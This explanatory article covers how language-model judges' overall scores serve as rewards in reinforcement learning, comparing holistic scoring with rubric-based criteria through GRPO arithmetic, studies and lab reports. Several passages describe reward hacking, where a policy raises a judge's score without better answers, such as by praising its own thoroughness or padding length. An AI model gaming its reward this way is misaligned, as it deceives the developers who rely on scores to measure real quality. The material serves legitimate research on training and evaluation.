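# Overall Judge Scores as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: Opacity, Auditing and Exploitation

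## How a judge's overall score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. When the policy is a language model, its outputs are text. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. No program can do this for tasks like writing a short story or a page of medical advice, so developers often use a judge, which is a person or another language model that reads each output and scores it.

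The simplest kind of mark is an overall score, which some authors call a holistic or freeform score. It is one number for the whole output, such as "7 out of 10" for an essay, with no separate marks for its qualities. A typical instruction to a language-model judge, printed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to rate the output from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and then to give a single integer. The instruction doesn't specify how much clarity makes up for an error of fact, so the judge has to settle that somehow each time it gives a score.

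### One training step

A common method for turning such numbers into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. A step starts with a prompt. The policy answers it several times over, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The size of this group varies a good deal: 64 outputs per question in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the work of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and 8 in that of Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The judge then scores every output in the group, and the algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far that output lies above or below its group's average, in standard deviations:

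$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar{r})^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's $G$ scores, and $s$ is the sample standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Take a group of four outputs with scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8. The average is 6, so the outputs lie −2, 0, 0 and +2 away from it. The squares of those gaps add up to 8. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.63, and the advantages come out at about −1.22, 0, 0 and +1.22. (Conventions differ slightly. The worked example by Yamani, in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, divides by $G-1$ as above, while Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide by $G$, which would make the outer values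 ±1.41.)

The calculation discards both the general level of the marks and the overall size of the gaps between them. A stricter judge with marks of 1, 3, 3 and 5 would produce exactly the same advantages. Marks of 5.9, 6, 6 and 6.1 also give −1.22, 0, 0 and +1.22, because dividing by the spread makes a tenth of a point count for as much as two whole points did before. A judge that gives four outputs nearly equal marks therefore pushes the policy as hard as one that gives them very different marks. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, as Bay and Yearick explain, so near-ties count for less.

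When all the outputs for a prompt get the same score, such as four 6s, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often when only a few marks are possible. On a set of 215,608 maths problems with answers marked right or wrong, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight with identical marks at 44%.

The last step is to update the model. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or a fragment of one) in an output receives that output's advantage. Training makes the tokens in the output that scored 8 more likely and those in the output that scored 4 less likely. The two outputs in the middle have no effect on the update. A clipping rule limits the size of each update. In Yamani's example, the new policy is 1.4 times as likely as the old one to produce a good answer, but the rule caps this ratio at 1.2 when calculating the update.

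*DeepSeekMath* also added a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Many later runs leave it out. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which is open-source training software, lists the penalty's default strength as zero, and Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty after seeing no benefit. Without it, clipping still limits the size of each step, but only the judge's scores determine its direction.

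Then the loop starts again with new prompts and a slightly different policy. Liu and colleagues ran it for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each score, they gave the judge as many processors as the training.

### What the policy receives

Many language-model judges write a paragraph of reasons along with the score. Writing the reasons may well change the score, and a developer can read them afterwards, but training uses only the score. In Hugging Face's software, for example, whatever function a developer plugs in as the judge must return a list of numbers, one per output, and the trainer uses nothing else from it.

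Suppose the output that scored 8 in the group above did so because it warned about a dangerous drug interaction that the other three missed. The policy receives only +1.22, applied equally to the warning, the friendly opening line and the bullet points, with no indication that the warning earned the score. It would have received the same +1.22 on the same tokens if the judge had given the 8 because the answer was long and looked thorough. Only repetition can separate these explanations. Over thousands of prompts, training strengthens whichever features tend to accompany high scores, whether or not the judge mentioned them or anyone wanted them.

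### Kinds of judge

A person can supply the scores directly, but training needs too many for this to be practical. The longest runs by Liu and colleagues used a batch size of 1,024 for up to 1,200 steps, which required more than a million scores.

One way round this is to train a reward model. Developers collect preference data, which are records of which of two outputs someone preferred, and train a model to give the preferred output the higher score. The trained model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. It learned what to reward from the examples, and has no written instructions that anyone could read or edit. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward model can also go stale, because it is usually trained on outputs from the policy as it was before training, and the more the policy changes, the less its outputs resemble those.

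The other option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. The instructions are in ordinary language, so a developer can change the scoring criteria by rewriting a sentence. Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

In practice, the two kinds of machine judge overlap. Liu and colleagues took small language models that could already follow judging instructions and trained them further to reproduce the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The larger model also later graded the finished policies. A stronger judge used to check the training judge's work in this way is called a reference judge, and its scores are better informed but still opinions.

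Judges also differ in whether they score one output at a time or compare two and pick the better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that single scores may miss subtle differences and can shift when the judge model changes, while the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight outputs need eight scores but make 28 pairs, and 64 outputs make 2,016. The order of presentation can also sway the choice, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison once in each order, which doubles the number of judgments. Liu and colleagues used single scores for most of their experiments, citing cost.

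A judge may also see a reference answer alongside the output. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that on a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials when it judged unaided, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misjudged, but the wrong answer it was shown had misled it. For open-ended work, the reference is usually one of many good answers. Gunjal and colleagues used answers from experts or stronger language models as references, and trained policies with and without them to compare the two.

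### The expected score

A language model doesn't simply hold one mark in mind. Before it prints a digit it assigns a probability to each mark it could give, and a developer can use all of those probabilities. The expected score is the average of the possible marks, weighted by probability:

$$s = \sum_{x} x\,p(x)$$

If a judge puts a probability of 0.5 on a mark of 6, 0.3 on 7 and 0.2 on 8, the expected score is 6.7. A second output, with 0.5 on 6, 0.4 on 5 and 0.1 on 7, has an expected score of 5.7. If the developer used only the most likely mark, both outputs would score 6, and training would not favour either one. Lee and colleagues used the expected score with marks from 1 to 10, and Liu and colleagues with marks from 0 to 9, to get a finer-grained signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, got a similar effect by asking a yes-or-no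 judge eight times and averaging the answers, so that six votes in favour gave a reward of 0.75.

Averaging the possible scores by their probabilities discards information about the judge's uncertainty. A judge that puts all its probability on 5 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 9 both produce an expected score of 5. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) note this loss in *JudgeMoE*, but still found that averaging usually beats taking the single most likely score.

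### Rubrics, exploitation and ground truth

The main alternative to a bare overall score is to write down what a good output should contain. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. If a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside the blood thinner warfarin, a short rubric might be:

- warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 1.0)
- tells the patient to speak to a doctor or pharmacist (weight 0.7)
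- uses plain language (weight 0.3)

There are two ways to get from the list to a reward. Under explicit aggregation the judge decides on each criterion separately and a fixed formula combines the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. An answer that gives the warning in plain language but never mentions a doctor earns (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0, or 0.65. Under implicit aggregation the judge reads all three criteria and then gives the whole answer one mark, perhaps 7 out of 10.

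Implicit aggregation therefore still produces an overall score, but from a judge that has been given a checklist. The line between this and scoring without a checklist is blurry, since an instruction that mentions helpfulness, accuracy and clarity is already a very thin rubric. The main difference is between a judge whose weighting is hidden and a formula that anyone can inspect. Results are mixed on which approach trains better models.

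Every judge makes mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them during training by raising the judge's score without raising the quality that the score is supposed to measure. For example, an answer about warfarin might gain two points by praising its own thoroughness, with no change to the advice. Such exploitation is a form of reward hacking, which Kenton and colleagues describe as the policy learning to exploit systematic errors in the reward signal. Random errors tend to cancel out over many prompts, but an error that favours the same feature every time has the same effect on training as a real preference. The update rule can produce this behaviour without any intent to deceive.

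Detecting exploitation with certainty requires ground truth, a check of correctness that doesn't depend on any judge. For example, the answer to 2 + 2 × 6 is 14, no matter how a judge scores an answer of 16. When a program computes the reward from ground truth, the reward is called verifiable. Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward amounts to a rubric with a single criterion that a program can test.

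Judges are most needed for tasks without ground truth, so exploitation is hard to study where it matters most. Kenton and colleagues therefore trained a policy on maths problems as though no answers were available. The judge's votes supplied the reward, and the researchers used the withheld answers to measure whether the policy was really improving. However, maths is an unusual subject, and a judge of essays may fail in different ways from a judge of maths solutions.

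### How the method developed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) began the modern line of work by training systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots without a programmed reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers asked for choices instead of scores because people found them easier to give in some domains. They then fitted a reward predictor to the choices, assuming that the probability of preferring one clip depends on the gap between the two clips' total predicted rewards. If the gap is zero, either clip is equally likely to be chosen; if it is one unit, the clip with the higher predicted reward has about a 73% chance. The researchers trained the policy on the predictor's rewards while people kept comparing new clips. Because the predictor supplied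 the rewards, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Five years later, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of those people with a language model. The model read two responses and one of 16 written principles, then picked the response that fitted the principle better. They combined 182,831 of these comparisons, all about harmlessness, with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a single reward model on the mixture. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges because they wanted a cheap way to evaluate chatbots. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The same year Lee and colleagues prompted a language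 model to score each new output from 1 to 10 during training, and used that score directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. By 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought that training on a language-model judge's verdicts could become a dominant approach for tasks without ground truth.

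## The case for one overall score

An overall judge is attractive mainly because it can score almost anything. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most alignment work as areas with no exact answer checker. In a post introducing their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues go further and argue that nearly every task is at least partly "fuzzy", meaning that no program can measure everything that matters about the result. Even coding, the standard example of checkable work, is fuzzy in places. Tests can confirm that a program gives the right outputs, but not that the next engineer will be able to maintain it. Writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research have no such tests.

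People could judge this work, but they read too slowly. The problem is worst for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, such as running code or browsing websites. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt by an agent can reach millions of tokens. One million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take someone reading at 250 words a minute about 50 hours. GRPO needs a group of attempts at each task, and reading eight of that length would take 400 hours.

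Checking programs are fast enough, but somebody has to write a new check for each kind of task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their tasks often take 50 to 200 steps, typically with a single reward at the end. Sometimes a program can supply that reward by checking for the right web address or a confirmed database transaction. Hu and colleagues describe a tension between making rewards reliable and making them scale, which is pushing developers to combine several kinds of reward.

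A language-model judge needs only instructions. Kenton and colleagues argue that this lets developers add training tasks without designing a reward function for each one. They expect current models to provide the scores for training the next generation.

### Trade-offs and unlisted faults

The second argument is that an overall judge can consider parts of an answer that no criterion covers. Suppose an answer to the patient on warfarin meets all three criteria in the earlier rubric but recommends ten times the normal dose of ibuprofen. Under explicit aggregation it earns full marks because no criterion mentions the dose, whereas a competent judge asked for one overall score could fail it.

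The developer could add a line about doses, but the next bad answer might tell the patient to stop taking warfarin. An overall judge might catch faults like these even if nobody predicted them. It can also weight each quality to suit the case. Plain language might matter a great deal to a frightened patient and very little to a pharmacist, but the formula weights it at 0.3 for both. Kenton and colleagues count this ability to handle conflicts between objectives among the advantages of a judge. Training results offer some support, since Gunjal and colleagues got better results from implicit aggregation than from explicit aggregation.

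One objection to overall scores is that nobody has defined "overall quality". One judge might fail an answer for a factual error and another might take off two points, and both would be following their instructions. Defenders of overall scores can reply that a list of criteria is an incomplete definition too. The warfarin rubric leaves out the dose and doesn't define "plain language". Its weights also most likely came from someone's overall sense of what matters in a medical answer.

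This reply is correct but incomplete. Writing a list doesn't remove the need for overall judgement, and a policy can score well on a list while doing badly at the task. But an overall judge can also miss things, and its omissions are much harder to find. A developer who sees the overdose answer get full marks under a rubric can find the gap and fill it.

### What laboratories report

Several developers now describe judge-based rewards in their training reports, although the best-known examples give criteria to the judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a family of models whose developers published the whole training process. According to *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a summary of the method, automatic checks provide the rewards for maths, code and instruction following, while a language-model judge scores general chat.

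*Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, describes a much wider use of judges. They score coding and search agents as well as chat for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail and the visual appeal of what the agent makes. These scores supplement any verified rewards. Moonshot uses judges because, it says, rules and task-specific checks have trouble capturing such fine differences. It also uses several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking and avoid fitting the policy too closely to one set of preferences.

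*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy acts as the judge, trained on rubric-based data, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek calls the scores highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations, but gives no measurements alongside the robustness claim. Because the judge shares all its weights with the policy, it might well miss the same errors.

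Moonshot and DeepSeek both rely on rubrics, so their reports support using language-model judges more than they support leaving out the criteria. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) comes closer to using a bare overall score. On tasks without checkable answers, its judge reads two responses and scores each for overall quality from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. The paper reports that policies trained with a language-model judge outperformed those trained with a conventional reward model or with verifiable rewards. However, at least one of the "verifiable" comparisons used a small language model as its checker, so it wasn't strictly a comparison with ground truth.

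*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe that uses one reward-model score for open-ended quality, gives the frankest account of the limits. Its developers found that the scores were noisy and that a higher score did not always mean a better response. They added a penalty for overly long responses. When they tried a more varied set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also left agent tasks out of this stage of training because the reward model couldn't reliably assess whether a response met a complicated set of constraints. Some of these problems may be due to their choice of judge, which was built on a fairly small language model with 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge might assess the constraints more reliably.

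*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a compromise in which the reward includes an overall score, but the weight of that score falls steadily over about 800 training steps.

### Scoring whole agent runs

One way to use overall scores for agents is to judge several complete runs side by side. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward function released in July 2025, uses a language model to score a group of attempts at the same task, each from 0 to 1, on how well it achieved the goal. The judge takes the goal from the agent's instructions. Developers can add criteria, but OpenPipe says the default ones work for most tasks. In its toy example, the task is to tell a joke about computers. A joke about computers crashing parties gets 0.9, a weaker one gets 0.5, and a fact about the colour of the sky gets 0.1.

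Comparing runs helps with poor calibration, a common weakness of judges. About 80% of the responses a well-calibrated judge scores at 0.8 are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes language-model judges as badly overconfident when developers read scores from their output probabilities. OpenPipe argues that relative scoring avoids the problem, because a judge can often rank two runs correctly even if it can't score either one accurately, and the overall level of the scores doesn't affect GRPO.

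A judge used with GRPO has to get the spacing between scores roughly right, although OpenPipe says that only the ranking matters. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three jokes give advantages of +1, 0 and −1. If the middle joke gets 0.8 instead, the ranking is the same but the advantages become about +0.69, +0.46 and −1.15, so training reinforces the middle joke as well as the best one.

OpenPipe, which developed RULER, reports that on four production tasks, small models trained with it beat the best large model the company had tried with prompting alone. On three of the four, they also slightly beat models trained with hand-made reward functions. These are the developer's own results on only four tasks, and the second comparison depends on how much care went into the hand-made rewards. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight runs, because very large groups can confuse the judge. Its suggestions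 for fixing inconsistent rankings include using a stronger judge and adding more specific criteria.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) applies relative judging to long research answers. One scheme it tests compares every pair of answers in a group and uses each answer's win rate as its reward. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

Comparing runs doesn't help if the judge can't tell whether any of them is right. *OpenReward* (2025) identifies this weakness in language-model judges, which often lack the knowledge to assess long, complex outputs. It lets the judge gather evidence with outside tools before giving a verdict. The judge still gives a single verdict, but each one takes more work.

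### Agreement with human raters

Teachers mark essays with both overall scores and scores for separate traits, so essay marking is a way to test which kind language models are better at giving. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight language models mark three collections of student essays and compared their marks with human ones. The essays in ASAP 2.0, by American students in grades 6 to 10, each had one overall mark. Those in ELLIPSE, by English learners, had separate marks for six traits, including cohesion, vocabulary and grammar. Those in DREsS, also by English learners, had marks for content, organisation and language.

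The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one. The table covers Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with the human raters. The short prompt contained little more than the scale and the names of any traits, and the long one contained the full marking guidelines.

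| Collection | Essays | Marks per essay | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, full guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 | one overall mark | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| ELLIPSE | 6,482 | six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |
| DREsS | 8,487 | three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |

All five models agreed more closely with people on the overall mark than on the average trait, whichever prompt they were given. The full guidelines improved agreement on the overall mark but lowered Llama's agreement on the traits. Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long descriptions given at once may interfere with one another.

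This evidence for overall scoring is weaker than it looks in the table. Each collection has different students, essays and raters, and no comparison uses the same essay marked both ways. Agreement also varies widely between traits. With the short prompt, Llama's agreement was 0.566 on cohesion, higher than its 0.533 on overall marks, but only 0.203 on grammar. Agreement also depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores Liu and colleagues trained their judges to reproduce, reached only 0.299 on the overall mark even with the full guidelines.

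Agreement with raters is also an imperfect guide to how a judge will perform in training. Llama marked grammar about a point lower than people did on average, which lowers its kappa. But if it took exactly one point off every answer, GRPO would cancel the difference by subtracting the group average. A collection of essays by thousands of students also contains some very good and very bad work, which should be fairly easy to tell apart, whereas a training judge often has to rank eight similar answers from the same policy.

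Llama's overall marks had a correlation of 0.47 with essay length, well below the 0.71 for human marks. This looks reassuring for a fixed set of essays, but the students weren't writing to raise Llama's marks. A policy in training can make all its answers longer if length raises the score, and keep doing so for hundreds of steps. Kucia and colleagues measured how well models mark existing essays, so their results can't settle what happens when a policy learns from the marks.

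### The gap between training and validation

Kenton and colleagues do have a training result that seems to favour judges. They split their maths problems at random into two halves, trained policies on one half, and tested them on the other. One policy learned from a judge's votes and another from verifiable rewards. The policy's reward on the training problems exceeded its reward on the test problems by much more with verifiable rewards than with the judge. The difference was even larger in experiments with fewer problems. The researchers write, "We don't understand why".

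A small gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones usually suggests that the policy has learned something general rather than memorised the training problems. But a trick that persuades a judge may work on any problem, so the reward can stay high on both sets while the answers are wrong. Such tricks probably don't fully explain the small gap, because it also appeared in runs where the same policy learned to criticise solutions as well as write them, and exploitation was much less of a problem in those runs.

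The smaller gap also didn't come with higher accuracy in maths. At its peak, the policy trained on verifiable rewards solved 77.3% of the validation problems, compared with 72.6% for the policy trained on the judge's votes alone.

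## The case for scoring separate criteria

A developer who sees that an answer about warfarin scored 5 out of 10 can't tell from the number what was wrong with it. Separate verdicts would show this. The earlier rubric gave a weight of 1.0 to warning about bleeding, 0.7 to sending the patient to a doctor or pharmacist, and 0.3 to plain language. Suppose answer A gives the warning in dense jargon and never mentions a doctor. Answer B tells the patient in plain words to ask a pharmacist, but leaves out the bleeding. Explicit aggregation gives both answers the same reward:

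$$r_A = \frac{1.0}{2.0} = 0.5, \qquad r_B = \frac{0.7 + 0.3}{2.0} = 0.5$$

The judge's log records 1, 0, 0 for A and 0, 1, 1 for B, so the developer can see that the two answers failed in different ways. That difference is lost in training, because GRPO receives only the overall score of 0.5 for each answer and gives both the same advantage.

### Finding the faults

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe their open-source software for rubric-based judging in *Autorubric* and give three reasons to score criteria independently. A judge that scores several qualities at once may rate some higher because another is good, which psychologists call a halo effect. Separate verdicts also let a developer measure how reliable the judge is on each criterion, and a system can use them to improve on the criteria it failed.

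Their chatbot test illustrates the second reason. Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 synthetic conversations on six criteria. Its verdicts on factual accuracy matched the reference labels 87% of the time. On length, it caught 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. A developer planning to train against this judge would want to know that, because a policy could make its answers longer with little risk of a penalty. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, though a second round of annotation checked half of them.

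In the experiment for the third reason, Llama 3.1 8B wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers. With a single vague line of instructions, the reviews scored 0.47 on a ten-criterion rubric. Another model then used the list of failed criteria to rewrite the instructions once. The score rose to 0.85, about the same as the 0.82 for reviews written with expert-curated instructions. A second judge, grading fresh reviews, found a smaller rise, from 0.58 to 0.74, and gave 0.78 to reviews written with the expert's instructions.

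The model that rewrote the instructions could read the list of failures, whereas a policy in GRPO gets only a number. When Rao and Callison-Burch used rubric scores as rewards in a small reinforcement learning run, the gain was much smaller. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on the 81 validation prompts they had also used to pick the best checkpoint. With a different judge, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be chance. The researchers could still see from the log that criteria about style, phrasing and format had improved most, while some about facts and content were still failing.

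### Smaller questions for the judge

A rubric may let a weaker and cheaper model do the judging, because "Does this answer mention bleeding?" is an easier question than "How good is this answer?" In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations to predict whether an answer meets one criterion. Rewards from this judge raised a policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts as text raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge.

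The small judge was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so its own verdicts reflect that model's judgments. When people audited 600 GPT-4o verdicts on a related dataset, they agreed with about 91% of them, and most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. Splitting a task into criteria therefore doesn't make every criterion easy to judge. Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy on overall scores from the same small model, so their result doesn't show that the method worked because of the separate criteria.

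Gunjal and colleagues used four judges to train policies on medical questions, with and without a rubric. With the smallest judge, Qwen-7B, the rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge it made almost no difference (24.9% and 25.0%), and with GPT-4o mini it raised the score from 25.3% to 27.9%. Rubrics helped the smallest judge most, but the benefit didn't shrink steadily as the judges got larger.

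Separate criteria also let a program do part of the judging. For example, a program could check a dose calculation while a language model judges the tone. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward in which a program extracts a value from the answer and checks it where it can. The same training loop includes both fully and partly verifiable tasks.

### Rubrics as Rewards

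Much of the later work builds on the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had stronger language models write a rubric for each one. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each classed as essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", meaning a common mistake to avoid.

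The rubric writers also saw a reference answer and included its content in the criteria. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric has one essential criterion for using the formula and another for recommending about 150, so a judge can apply it without knowing how doctors treat acidosis.

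The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, the judge was GPT-4o mini, and training ran for 300 steps of GRPO. The researchers compared five rewards:

- an overall score from 1 to 10, based on the prompt and the answer alone
- an overall score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer for comparison
- explicit aggregation of four generic criteria, such as conciseness, with equal weights and the same list for every prompt
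- explicit aggregation of the prompt's own rubric, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall
- implicit aggregation of the prompt's own rubric, with one mark from 1 to 10

They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative improvement over the plain overall score was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, and it slightly outperformed the overall score with a reference answer. The generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones because they missed what each prompt required.

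Another experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All three rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Overall score | 23.9% |
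| Overall score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain overall score by 12 points, but its lead fell to 4.2 points when the judge giving the overall score also saw a reference answer. Developers who have good reference answers can therefore get much of the benefit without writing any criteria.

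The best evidence that the criteria themselves help is the 8.1-point gap between the plain overall score and the rubric written without a reference answer. The gap probably isn't mainly due to GPT-4o mini using knowledge from the stronger model that wrote the rubric, because in a related test, rubrics written by the much weaker Qwen-7B-Instruct still produced a policy that scored 31.9%.

HealthBench is a favorable test for this method because it also grades answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o mini supplied the training rewards and graded the policies in the main comparison, so a policy that had learned the grader's quirks could also have scored higher on the test. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its questions have known answers, and the improvement there was much smaller.

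### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The best reward in these experiments was still one overall score, from a judge that was given the criteria but whose weighting of them nobody can see. The results therefore support writing a list of criteria much more strongly than they support adding up separate verdicts on them. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the developer.

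A weighted sum may do worse because it lets easy criteria make up for a critical one. Answer B earned half marks without warning the patient about bleeding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by keeping the wording of medical criteria fixed and changing only how they were combined. After training on a weighted sum, a policy covered more of the items on its rubrics, but it got the main decision right less often. Its score for this on separate criteria from physicians fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Grouping the criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third.

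The paper's proposed method, ProRubric, also adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids a whole group. It reached 36.8, well above the weighted sum but still far below the untrained model.

Later work uses both kinds of aggregation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses the implicit kind: two judges each read the whole rubric and give a rating from 1 to 5, and the reward gives more weight to the judge whose output probabilities show more confidence. In *MatrixReward* (2026), explicit judging scored slightly higher than implicit judging, averaging 63.02 against 62.23 on four benchmarks, but used almost four times as many tokens (2.00 billion against 0.52 billion). *MatrixReward* defines "implicit" differently from the earlier paper, so the two results don't contradict each other. Its implicit judge still returns a verdict on every criterion, but in one request, while explicit judging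 uses several. A formula weights the verdicts in both cases.

### The credit-assignment argument

Credit assignment is the problem of working out what earned a reward. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue that overall judgements make it harder, and they analyse a judge that compares two answers. Let $\Delta_m$ be how much better the first answer really is on criterion $m$. If the judge considers only that criterion, they model its probability of choosing the first answer as

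$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sensitive the judge is to a difference. The probability is 50% when the answers are equally good and approaches 100% as the first one pulls ahead. A holistic judge considers all $K$ criteria together, giving criterion $\ell$ an implicit weight $\alpha_\ell$, and the weights add up to 1. Its probability of choosing the first answer is

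$$p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big), \qquad Z_m = \sum_{\ell \neq m} \alpha_\ell \Delta_\ell$$

The difference on criterion $m$ is now multiplied by a fraction $\alpha_m$, and $Z_m$ adds the differences on the other criteria. Suppose there are three equally weighted criteria and $\beta$ is 1. The first answer is better by 2 units on the bleeding warning and worse by 1 unit on each of the other criteria. A judge that considers only the warning prefers the first answer 88% of the time. For the holistic judge, the differences cancel, since (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, so it prefers the first answer only 50% of the time despite the better warning.

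Motwani and colleagues measure this dilution with Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much one verdict reveals about $\Delta_m$. Let $v = p(1-p)$ be the variance of a judge's choice, which is largest for a coin toss. The ratio of the holistic judge's information to the single-criterion judge's then comes to

$$\alpha_m^2 \times \frac{v_{\text{hol}}}{v_{\text{crit}}}$$

When both choices are close to a coin toss, this ratio is about $\alpha_m^2$. A holistic verdict then carries about 1/9 as much information about any one of three equally weighted criteria as a separate verdict on that criterion would. With 13 equally weighted criteria, the number in the paper's fiction rubric, it carries about 1/169 as much.

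The researchers call the analysis informal. It assumes that both judges follow the same curve with the same $\beta$, so that a question about originality alone is no noisier than a question about the whole story. It also assumes that the holistic judge adds up the differences with fixed weights, although defenders of overall scores value them partly because a judge can change the weights to suit the case. Finally, it treats $Z_m$ as fixed, which favours the holistic judge, because in practice nobody can separate $Z_m$ from the criterion's own contribution.

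Scoring 13 criteria separately also takes 13 comparisons instead of one. With 13 independent holistic verdicts, the ratio would rise from 1/169 to 1/13. Holistic verdicts would still be at a large disadvantage, but this matters only if the goal is to learn about each criterion. A developer who cares only about the weighted total can learn about it directly from a holistic verdict. And if the training software adds the separate verdicts into one reward, the policy again receives a mixture, though perhaps a less noisy one.

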